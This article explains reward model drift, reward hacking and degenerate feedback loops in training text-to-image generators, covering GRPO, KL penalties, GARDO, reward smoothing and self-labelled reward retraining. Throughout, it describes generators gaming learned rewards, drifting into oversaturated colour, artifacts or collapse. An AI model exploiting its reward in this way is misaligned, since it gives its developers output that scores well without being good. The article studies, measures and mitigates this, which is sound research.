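# Reward model drift and degenerate feedback in the training of generative image models

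## How is an image generator trained against a learned reward, and what can drift?

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them to imitate a large collection of captioned images, then often fine-tune them to produce pictures that people like better. Fine-tuning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so a second network, the reward model, scores the pictures in their place. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. As the generator's pictures change, the score can stop tracking quality. If developers retrain the reward model on those pictures, which pictures it scores highly can also change, and this is called reward model drift. Degenerate feedback is a loop in which the generator and the reward model reinforce each other's errors, so that a defect or a narrow style spreads.

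Most current generators are diffusion or flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into a picture through a series of small denoising steps. A diffusion model learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training pictures. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as the dominant approach in recent image models. Flow matching blends a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts at pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. Neither training objective includes a term for whether people would like the result.

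### Reward models

A reward model usually learns from pairs. Someone looks at two pictures made from the same prompt $c$ and picks one. The standard way of turning such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring one picture depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

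Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over all the labelled pairs. If one picture scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and no particular score means "good". The labels also provide no direct evidence about pictures unlike any that people compared.

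The running example from here on is a slight preference for saturated colour. Suppose that people shown two equally good pictures choose the more vivid one 55% of the time. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then gives the vivid picture a bonus of about 0.2 points, since $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$. This bonus correctly reflects what people chose among pictures of the kind they saw.

Three families of reward model recur in the literature. For the first, ImageReward, trained annotators ranked four to nine pictures per prompt, which gave 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ImageReward*). The model agreed with held-out human choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as individual annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). The second, PickScore, comes from a web application in which people generated pictures for their own purposes and clicked on the one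 they preferred. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained it on 583,747 such examples and measured 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts who had to guess the users' choices and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half a point for some ties). The third is the Human Preference Score (HPS). For its second version, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images.

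Human choices are so noisy that a reward model's 0.2-point leaning towards vivid colour would be hard to notice in its accuracy figure. The leaning would even raise accuracy a little, because the labels share it.

Which pictures people compare matters as much as how many comparisons they make. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *HPSv3* that earlier preference models learned mainly from the outputs of Stable Diffusion, an older open generator, and its variants. The HPS v2 data also include other generators and some real photographs, but no generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and no high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the scale. HPSv3 adds newer generators and high-quality photographs, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons. With a broader dataset, a generator's outputs can change more before they fall outside the range that people have judged, but no dataset can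 cover every kind of image that optimisation might produce.

### Two ways of using the score

Fine-tuning methods divide, in the scheme of *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, according to whether they use the reward model's gradient.

The reward gradient is the more direct route. A reward model is a differentiable function of the image, so calculus gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. Training passes that signal back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. The loss is simply the score with its sign reversed, which *ImageReFL* (2025) writes as

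$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -R\big(\mathcal{F}_\theta(x_T, T, c),\, c\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\theta$ is the whole chain from noise $x_T$ to finished picture. Going back through the whole chain costs a lot of memory, and Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found that it can also make the gradients explode. They got the best return on computation by differentiating through the last step alone. Xu and colleagues had instead picked a random step from the last stretch of denoising, and they mixed in the ordinary pre-training loss to slow overfitting.

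Clark and colleagues' method reached high values on one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. But the gradient points towards whatever raises the score, including changes that no person would count as an improvement, and the same team used their method to produce adversarial examples, which are images made to fool a classifier. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient-based methods are more prone to exploiting a reward for this reason.

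Policy-gradient methods, the other route, need only the score itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a sequence of decisions, with the generator as the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the system that decides. Each step of a standard diffusion sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the generator predicts. The probability of each step is therefore easy to compute, and training can raise the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring pictures:

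$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

Here the reward $r$ can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file, among other rewards. The method is inefficient because the generator has to find better images by sampling them.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that came to images from language models. Flow-matching samplers posed an obstacle, because once the starting noise is set they always produce the same picture, and a policy gradient needs chance variation at each step. Liu and colleagues removed the obstacle by adding noise during sampling in a way that preserves the distribution of images at every step. The training loop, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, then generates a group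 of $G$ pictures for one prompt, scores them all, and works out how far each lies above or below the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of picture $i$. Training makes the steps that produced the picture more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For example, two groups of four images might each include a vivid image, B, that receives the 0.2-point bonus. The images in the first group differ a good deal in quality, while those in the second are equally good apart from B's colour.

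| | A | B (vivid) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, quality differs | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Advantage | −1.41 | −0.32 | +0.41 | +1.32 |
| Score, quality equal | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

In the mixed group, the bonus barely matters, and training still makes B less likely. In the even group, B receives the largest advantage in the table only because of its colour. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a bonus of 0.002 would have given B the same advantage of 1.73. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore become a strong training signal when a group's pictures differ in little else. Such groups should become more common as training removes the more obvious faults.

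GRPO has two brakes. The first limits each update: the objective compares the new and old probability of every denoising step and clips the ratio, so that no single batch of pictures can pull the generator very far. Many small updates in the same direction can still carry it a long way, and the KL penalty addresses that. It subtracts from the objective a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current generator $\pi_\theta$ and the starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

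$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

For flow models with added noise, Liu and colleagues show that this penalty is proportional, at each step, to the squared difference between the velocities that the two versions predict. In their tests, a well-chosen penalty reduced the reward only slightly (a PickScore of 23.31, against 23.41 without it) but required longer training. The penalty applies to changes that improve the pictures as well as to those that spoil them. It also leaves the reward model unchanged, so vivid colour still earns a bonus, though the penalty reduces the net gain.

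### The discriminator

A different kind of judge comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. There a generator $G$ trains against a discriminator $D$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data and not from the generator. The two have opposite aims:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

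In practice one or more updates of the discriminator alternate with an update of the generator. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated pictures. Suppose a certain kind of oversaturated sunset is three times as common among the generator's outputs as among the reference images. The best discriminator gives it 1/4, and the generator loses by producing it. Once the shares match, the value rises to 1/2 and the pressure stops. If the two distributions agree everywhere, $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere and has nothing left to teach.

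A discriminator's output can serve as the reward in a policy-gradient method, and Black and colleagues mention earlier work by Fan and Lee that used no other reward. A preference model is meant to estimate which picture people would choose, regardless of what the generator currently produces. A discriminator's correct output does depend on what the generator produces, so it has to change as the generator changes. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator can make the generator collapse onto a few outputs. A discriminator also rewards resemblance to the reference images, so if those images are too vivid, the generator will be trained to match them.

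### What can drift

People use "drift" for several problems that need different remedies. A simple check that helps tell them apart is to set aside a panel of images before training and have the reward model rescore them periodically.

A fixed reward model always gives the same picture the same score, so only the generator's pictures change during training. At first, a little more saturation yields pictures that people do choose slightly more often. After many updates, the skies are more vivid than anything in the labelled pairs, and the score may still be rising even though people have begun to prefer the duller version. The 0.2-point bonus for saturation matched people's preferences on the labelled pictures but doesn't match them on the new ones. This is distribution shift, since the reward model itself has not drifted. Hong and colleagues saw a generator trained on HPS move towards over-saturated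 images. In video, *CoRe* (2026) reports that the gap between the scores of generated and real clips grew under a fixed reward model but stayed near zero when the reward model was trained alongside the generator.

Reward model drift shows up on the panel because retraining changes the reward model's weights, so the same pictures get different scores. This drift can be good or bad. If people label fresh pairs from the generator and reject the garish pictures, the bonus for saturation shrinks or turns negative, as intended. If the old reward model labels the pairs instead, by choosing the picture it scores higher, the more vivid of two equally good pictures wins every time, whereas human judges would have chosen it 55% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels will learn a much larger bonus for saturation. *CoRe* also describes a less obvious cause of drift. When a video generator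 shares part of its network with the reward model, training the generator changes the features the reward model uses to compute its score.

Degenerate feedback requires both kinds of change at once. The generator shifts towards vivid pictures, those pictures enter the reward model's training data, and the reward model's bonus for vividness grows, which pushes the generator further. On the panel, vivid pictures score higher each round while the generator's outputs also become more vivid. This can happen even if neither network is badly wrong at the start. Freezing the reward model would stop the loop, but the generator could then move towards images that the frozen model scores unreliably. The alternative is to keep retraining the reward model and include data that the generator did not produce or influence, such as reference images or new human judgements.

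The phrase "degenerate feedback" is rare in work on image generators. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (November 2025), which introduced a method called Adv-GRPO, Mao, Chen and colleagues write that retraining the reward model against reference images "prevents degenerate feedback loops". Their usage is broader than the one above. They retrain when generated pictures outscore the reference images on average, which they call potential reward hacking, and this can happen before the reward model has ever been retrained.

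Most of the literature also uses the term "reward hacking", which Hong and colleagues define as optimising an imperfect proxy so that performance on the true objective gets worse. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), which puts the field at more than 200 papers since mid-2025, has a section titled "Reward Hacking Mitigation" that lists oversaturated colour among the symptoms. The term covers both a frozen reward model that no longer scores the generator's images reliably and a retrained one that has picked up the generator's faults, so readers have to check in each paper whether the reward model's weights changed during training.

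## What goes wrong when the reward model stays fixed?

A fixed reward model's scores stop reflecting image quality only when the generator starts producing different images. Hong and colleagues studied how this happens by training one generator against several fixed rewards and tracking other scores not used in training.

### One generator, four rewards

Their generator, Janus-Pro-1B, has about a billion parameters and builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, instead of denoising it. They fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps in each of four set-ups, which differed in the reward. One used HPS. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, and rewarded images in which it found the objects named in the prompt. A third used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last combined HPS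 with the detector.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour |
| Object detector | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Prompt match | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

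The combined reward produced steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated and unrealistic. Three broader measures, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Under HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, and the charts for that run end there.

The generators in every set-up produced the same kind of artifact, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward discouraged this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that human annotators had marked as containing such artifacts. They checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half a point.

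| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

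With 202 pairs, coin-flipping would land within about seven points of 0.5 nineteen times in twenty. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than chance, while the aesthetic score and MANIQA favoured the flawed image more often than chance would explain. The detector and ORM failed differently. They gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs, and when their scores did differ, the clean image won about three times in four. A reward that ties puts no pressure on the generator to avoid a bent racket, and a reward that favours flawed images pushes the generator towards them. (ArtifactReward, the extra reward that Hong and colleagues built as a remedy, reached 0.80.)

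Training that introduces artifacts does not always make the pictures worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o grades the images, training on HPS raised the one-billion-parameter model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45. It lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's realism from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised its aesthetics grade from 0.55 to 0.65. A likely reason for the difference in realism is that the smaller model started with more obvious faults, which HPS could correctly penalise.

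### Why optimisation finds the errors

Write a reward model's score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality of the picture and $e$ is the model's error. Training reinforces pictures with a high $s$, and a picture can score high because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. If quality and error vary independently, with normal distributions and an average error of zero, the expected error of a picture is

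$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \bar{s})$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Suppose quality has a spread of 1 and error a spread of 0.5. A picture that scores one point above average then owes 0.2 of that point to overestimation. If training removes the obvious faults, so that the spread of quality shrinks to 0.25, the share due to error rises to 0.8. A stronger generator should therefore give the reward model's mistakes more weight.

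In this simple model, high-scoring pictures are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. Selection therefore explains why pictures improve less than expected, but not why they get worse. The decline comes from distribution shift, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking to the same cause.

The preference for saturated colour shows how the two combine. Suppose the images in each labelled pair differ by at most one step of saturation, and the reward model extends the 0.2-point bonus linearly, but people's liking for the images levels off and then falls as saturation increases.

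| Extra steps of saturation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus from the reward model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Bonus that people would give | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

By the fifth step, the score has risen by a full point, but people like the picture no better than the original. The score alone doesn't show where it diverges from people's preferences, because the reward model had no labels for pictures at that point.

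Training runs show the same rise and fall. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator whose training reward at first rose together with its PickScore, which was not used in training. With longer training, PickScore stalled or fell. The generator had begun to drift towards an anime style and to add people the prompt had not mentioned, because the reward model scored pictures of people higher.

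More labels help but do not remove the problem. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about five million human votes over the outputs of more than 100 generators. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures to make the reward model less sensitive to them. When they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best of five checkpoints beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. For Ideogram-4, which started from a higher rank on a public leaderboard of human votes, the figure was 26.6%. More votes did help when the team combined the preference score with checks on the content of the image. The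 win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes to 64.2% with one trained on the full set.

### Restraining the generator

Since the trouble starts when the generator moves away from familiar images, an obvious response is to hold it back with the KL penalty. If training with the penalty ran to the exact optimum, the resulting distribution of images would be

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

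where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting generator, $R$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two pictures that are equally good and equally likely at the start, one of which scores 0.2 higher because of its colour. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum makes the vivid picture 1.2 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 7, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it is nearly 500 million. The penalty controls how far an error in the reward gets amplified, but the vivid picture comes out ahead at every setting.

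*PRDP* (2024) gives early evidence that the penalty helps. It reports training with 45 animal names as prompts, where the reward came from an aesthetic predictor that scores the image without using the prompt. A policy-gradient method without a penalty produced similar pictures for every animal. A method with the penalty built in still drew the requested animal, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

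He et al. measured the downsides of the penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, an automated test that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. GenEval uses a fixed rule rather than a learned model of preference, and it doesn't measure how attractive a picture is. They used HPSv3 and PickScore as outside checks.

| | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
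|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The penalty kept image quality at or above its original level, but the generator learned much less of the task in the same number of steps. The penalised run also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though that change made little difference by itself. A strong penalty also hurt performance on a counting test. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time without a penalty, 27% with a weak one and 9% with one four times as strong.

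The right penalty strength is also hard to find. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the larger generator SDXL produced good images at a penalty setting of 10, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU hours.

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It measures each picture's uncertainty as the share of other pictures in the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 45% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.5. GARDO applies the penalty only to the most uncertain pictures, about 10% of the total.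 It also replaces the reference version with the current generator at least every 100 gradient steps, and gives more weight to high-scoring pictures that differ from the others in their group.

As the table shows, GARDO matched the GenEval score of the unpenalised run and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 still ended slightly below its starting value. Without the extra weight for unusual pictures, HPSv3 fell further, to 8.61, so the selective penalty was only partly responsible for limiting the damage. Replacing the reference version also has a drawback, because the penalty then limits how fast the generator changes but no longer limits how far it can change in total. The selection also depends on the other scores being right when the training reward is wrong. If all three favour saturated colour, the selection will not pick out a garish picture.

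GRPO uses clipping to limit each update, but in standard Flow-GRPO training it worked in only one direction. Clipping never stopped an update that raised the probability of a high-scoring image too far, and it stopped updates in the other direction only at the last denoising step. *GRPO-Guard* traces this to a bias in the probability ratios of flow models. Correcting the bias made clipping about equally common in both directions and reduced the loss of image quality.

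### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, change the reward gradient that the generator follows instead of restricting how far the generator can move. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image cause a large jump in a classifier's output. A reward model should be least reliable where its score changes steeply, so they measure sharpness as the largest drop in score that a small change to the image can cause. As they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All these quantities change during training, so a shared trend over time could account for part of the correlation.

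Their method replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of radius $\rho$:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

Each update first shifts the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then computes the gradient at that point. It does the same with the generator's weights. Training then no longer favors isolated spikes in the score, because the points around them score low.

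The clearest result is for AlignProp, a reward-gradient method. Without smoothing, AlignProp raised HPS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With smoothing, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. Smoothing produced only small gains with ReFL, the reward-gradient method that Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, raising HPS from 34.95 to 35.81 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13. Smoothing raised the training score as well as the outside scores, so some of the benefit may come from better optimisation generally rather than from less hacking.

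Smoothing should help most with errors that a tiny change can trigger. It should help less with the bonus for saturation, which rises gently over a wide range. Taking the lowest score among nearby pictures lowers every picture's score by about the same amount, so the gradient still points towards more colour.

### Does restraint only buy time?

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, doubt that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. In their experiments, the penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards. This suggests that the penalty mainly delays hacking. They based the comparison on looking at images and report no measurements for it.

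Measurements on language models gave similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of the true objective. The gold score depended only on how far the trained model had moved from its starting version, regardless of the penalty's strength. The paper likens the penalty's effect to stopping training early.

For image generators, the best evidence to the contrary is in *GARDO*. *GARDO* repeats its GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that does not need the probability of each denoising step, and continues the penalised run until it has nearly caught up.

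| | Steps | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 22.59 | 14.57 |

If the penalty only delayed the decline in image quality, the pictures should look about equally bad at GenEval scores of 0.90 and 0.94. On HPSv3, the penalised run is still above its starting value, while the free run has lost four points. On PickScore, though, both runs are well below their starting values and only 0.11 apart. The penalised run was also getting worse on both measures between steps 400 and 1,200, and the last few points of GenEval may be the most damaging to gain. The GARDO run is harder to reconcile with the view of Liang and colleagues,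 since it scored highest on GenEval and on both outside measures.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the form of the restraint could matter. The usual penalty compares predicted velocities, so it penalizes a change in the route from noise to picture even if the finished pictures stay the same, and it controls the pictures only indirectly. Passaro and colleagues added a term that compares the finished pictures with those of the original generator. At equal reward, this reduced drift from the original by up to 12% and increased diversity by up to 29%, compared with the usual penalty alone.

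Generators that reach the same reward can be damaged to different degrees, and a penalty can sometimes do more than delay the damage. For errors that the penalty cannot target specifically, it only delays the damage. If a generator keeps gaining reward from saturation, its images will eventually become too saturated unless the penalty is strong enough to stop the change altogether, and a penalty that strong also blocks real improvements.

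Adding more rewards has similar limits. Liang and colleagues found that a generator trained on GenEval alone left out backgrounds, and that adding HPS restored them. HPS also delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still take over in long runs, so they recommend stopping training early.

Ban and colleagues added automatic detectors for two faults seen in an earlier run, garbled text and an unwanted photographic style. Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors gave a win rate of 52.6% over the original FLUX.2-dev. Using the detectors only to cancel the preference reward for faulty pictures gave 63.5%, because the generator then earned nothing for passing them. But the same recipe without detectors had reached 64.2%, so the detectors mainly changed which faults appeared, rather than improving overall quality. Developers can also build detectors only for faults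 they have already noticed.

### How developers notice

The easiest way to detect reward hacking is to score the generator's images with other reward models not used in training. If the training score rises while the other scores stall or fall, the generator is probably exploiting something specific to the training reward. *GRPO-Guard* combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a single "gold score" for this purpose.

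Checking the reward against outside models works only if those models make different mistakes from the reward model. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with the reward, so a developer who watched only those two would have seen steady progress. An outside score also stops being independent once the training method uses it. *GARDO* reports ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen measures, but its method uses both to help decide which pictures receive the penalty, so its HPSv3 and PickScore results are better evidence.

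General-purpose AI models can also act as judges, but their results conflict. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev in two separate runs, one using only their own reward model and the other only PickScore. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the generator trained on their reward model had a win rate of 50.7% over the original, and the one trained on PickScore had 46.1%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 41.7% and 51.7%. The two sets of rates differ on which reward did more harm and on whether each generator improved.

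Human comparisons come closer to what the reward was meant to measure. The evaluators in *GRPO-Guard* compared 100 pairs of images per task and clearly favoured the generator with corrected clipping over the standard one, which supports what the outside scores had indicated. But with 100 pairs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a small decline would go unnoticed. Kim and Sim had 17 evaluators and treat the result only as supporting evidence. Large numbers of votes are available mainly to those who run a public voting site, as Ban and colleagues do. In blind votes on their site, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points after training with their full recipe, with margins of error of about 14 points. Preference models are also trained on quick votes between two pictures, so if voters tend to choose the more vivid picture, this would affect both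 the reward and the human comparisons used to check it.

Diversity measures detect a different symptom, a generator that gives nearly the same picture every time. They use a vision model to convert several pictures from one prompt into feature vectors, then average the distances between them. A fall like the one from 21.84 to 11.78 under DiffusionNFT is a clear warning. A high score is less informative, because varied scenes can all have the same garish sky. GARDO's training rewarded distance between the same kind of features that the diversity score uses, so its gain on that score partly reflects that reward.

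The distance between the generator's pictures and those of its original version is not a reliable measure of improvement either. When Kim and Sim applied smoothing to two reward-gradient methods, the outside scores improved for both, but the distance fell sharply for one (from 76 to 49) and rose slightly for the other (from 89 to 93).

The damage is easier to see with some rewards than with others. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected pictures and drift away from the kinds of image they originally produced. If the reward measures only whether the text in a picture is spelled correctly, the rest of the picture can deteriorate, and the drift is easy to see. PickScore scores the whole image, so pictures that have drifted still look good, and people inspecting them can easily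 miss the change.

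## How can a reward model trained on the generator's outputs reinforce a defect?

A frozen reward model fails because it has no labels for the kinds of picture that the generator learns to make. Retraining it on labeled examples of those pictures can remove a defect or entrench it, depending on where the labels come from. New human labels add information that the old reward model lacked. Labeling every output as a negative example, as in discriminator training, penalizes whatever is more common in the outputs than in the reference images. But if the reward model labels the new pictures, or the generator scores its own, the labels contain only what is already in the weights, including the errors.

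### The self-labelled loop

With the slight preference for saturated colour as the defect, one round of the loop runs as follows.

1. The generator trains against the reward model, which gives vivid pictures a bonus of 0.2 points, and its pictures become more vivid.
2. The developer samples pairs of these pictures, and the reward model marks the higher-scoring picture in each pair as the winner.
3. The developer adds the pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model.
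4. The generator trains against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

The damage happens in step 3, because the reward model always picks the more vivid of two equally good pictures. How much the bonus grows depends on the mix of human labels and self-made ones:

| Share of self-labelled pairs | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid picture wins | 55% | 64% | 77.5% | 91% |
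| Learned bonus (points) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

With a 1.2-point bonus for vivid colour, a vivid picture outscores a duller one that is one point better in quality. The table assumes that the pairs differ only in colour. Where they also differ in quality, the same labelling exaggerates the quality gap, which partly offsets the colour bonus. This offset shrinks as training makes the pictures more similar in quality.

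A less extreme procedure is to draw each label at random, using the reward model's predicted probabilities. The vivid picture then wins 55% of the even pairs, and retraining reproduces the same 0.2-point bonus. The bonus no longer grows on average, but nothing corrects random changes in it. With 10,000 even pairs per round, chance shifts the bonus by about 0.02 points each time. If each reward model learns only from its predecessor's labels, those shifts typically add up to about 0.2 points over 100 rounds.

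Self-labelling also turns the reward model's guesses into training data. In the earlier example, no labelled pair supported the reward model's high scores for extreme saturation, but after a round of self-labelling, thousands do. If the same reward model also labels the held-out pairs, the usual accuracy check won't reveal the problem, because the retrained version will agree with nearly all of those labels.

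### Generators that score their own pictures

The shortest version of the loop has no separate reward model at all. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, start from the idea that a generator should find its better pictures easier to denoise. They take a finished picture $z_0$ (in the compressed form that the generator works with), blend it with fresh noise $\epsilon$ as in flow-matching training to get $z_t$, and measure how accurately the generator recovers that noise:

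$$S(z_0,c) = -\log\Big(\text{mean}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2\Big) $$

The score, called self-confidence, is the reward in GRPO. It depends on the generator's weights $\theta$, so every update to the generator also changes the scorer.

A blank picture can earn a high reward because it is very easy to denoise. Kim and Cho ran into this problem when they trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, and also when they generated the candidate pictures without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. In both cases the average self-confidence rose sharply, and the pictures then lost their texture or went blank. A KL penalty alone did not prevent this.

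With those two settings under control, they report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.65 to 0.71 on GenEval and from 0.61 to 0.67 on a test of rendering requested text. When they computed the score with a frozen copy of the original generator instead of the current one, the model reached only 0.69 and 0.61. They conjecture that the scores become more reliable as the generator improves. If so, a self-produced reward can drift in a useful direction, at least for a while.

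Later measurements weaken that result. In November 2026, Lee, Kim and Choi (*CANDOR*) evaluated the public version of Kim and Cho's trained model and found almost no gain over the original. They also trained a new model on self-confidence with their own recipe, which matched Kim and Cho's reported settings except for the type of processor, and it got much worse. The size of a compressed image file roughly measures how much detail the image contains.

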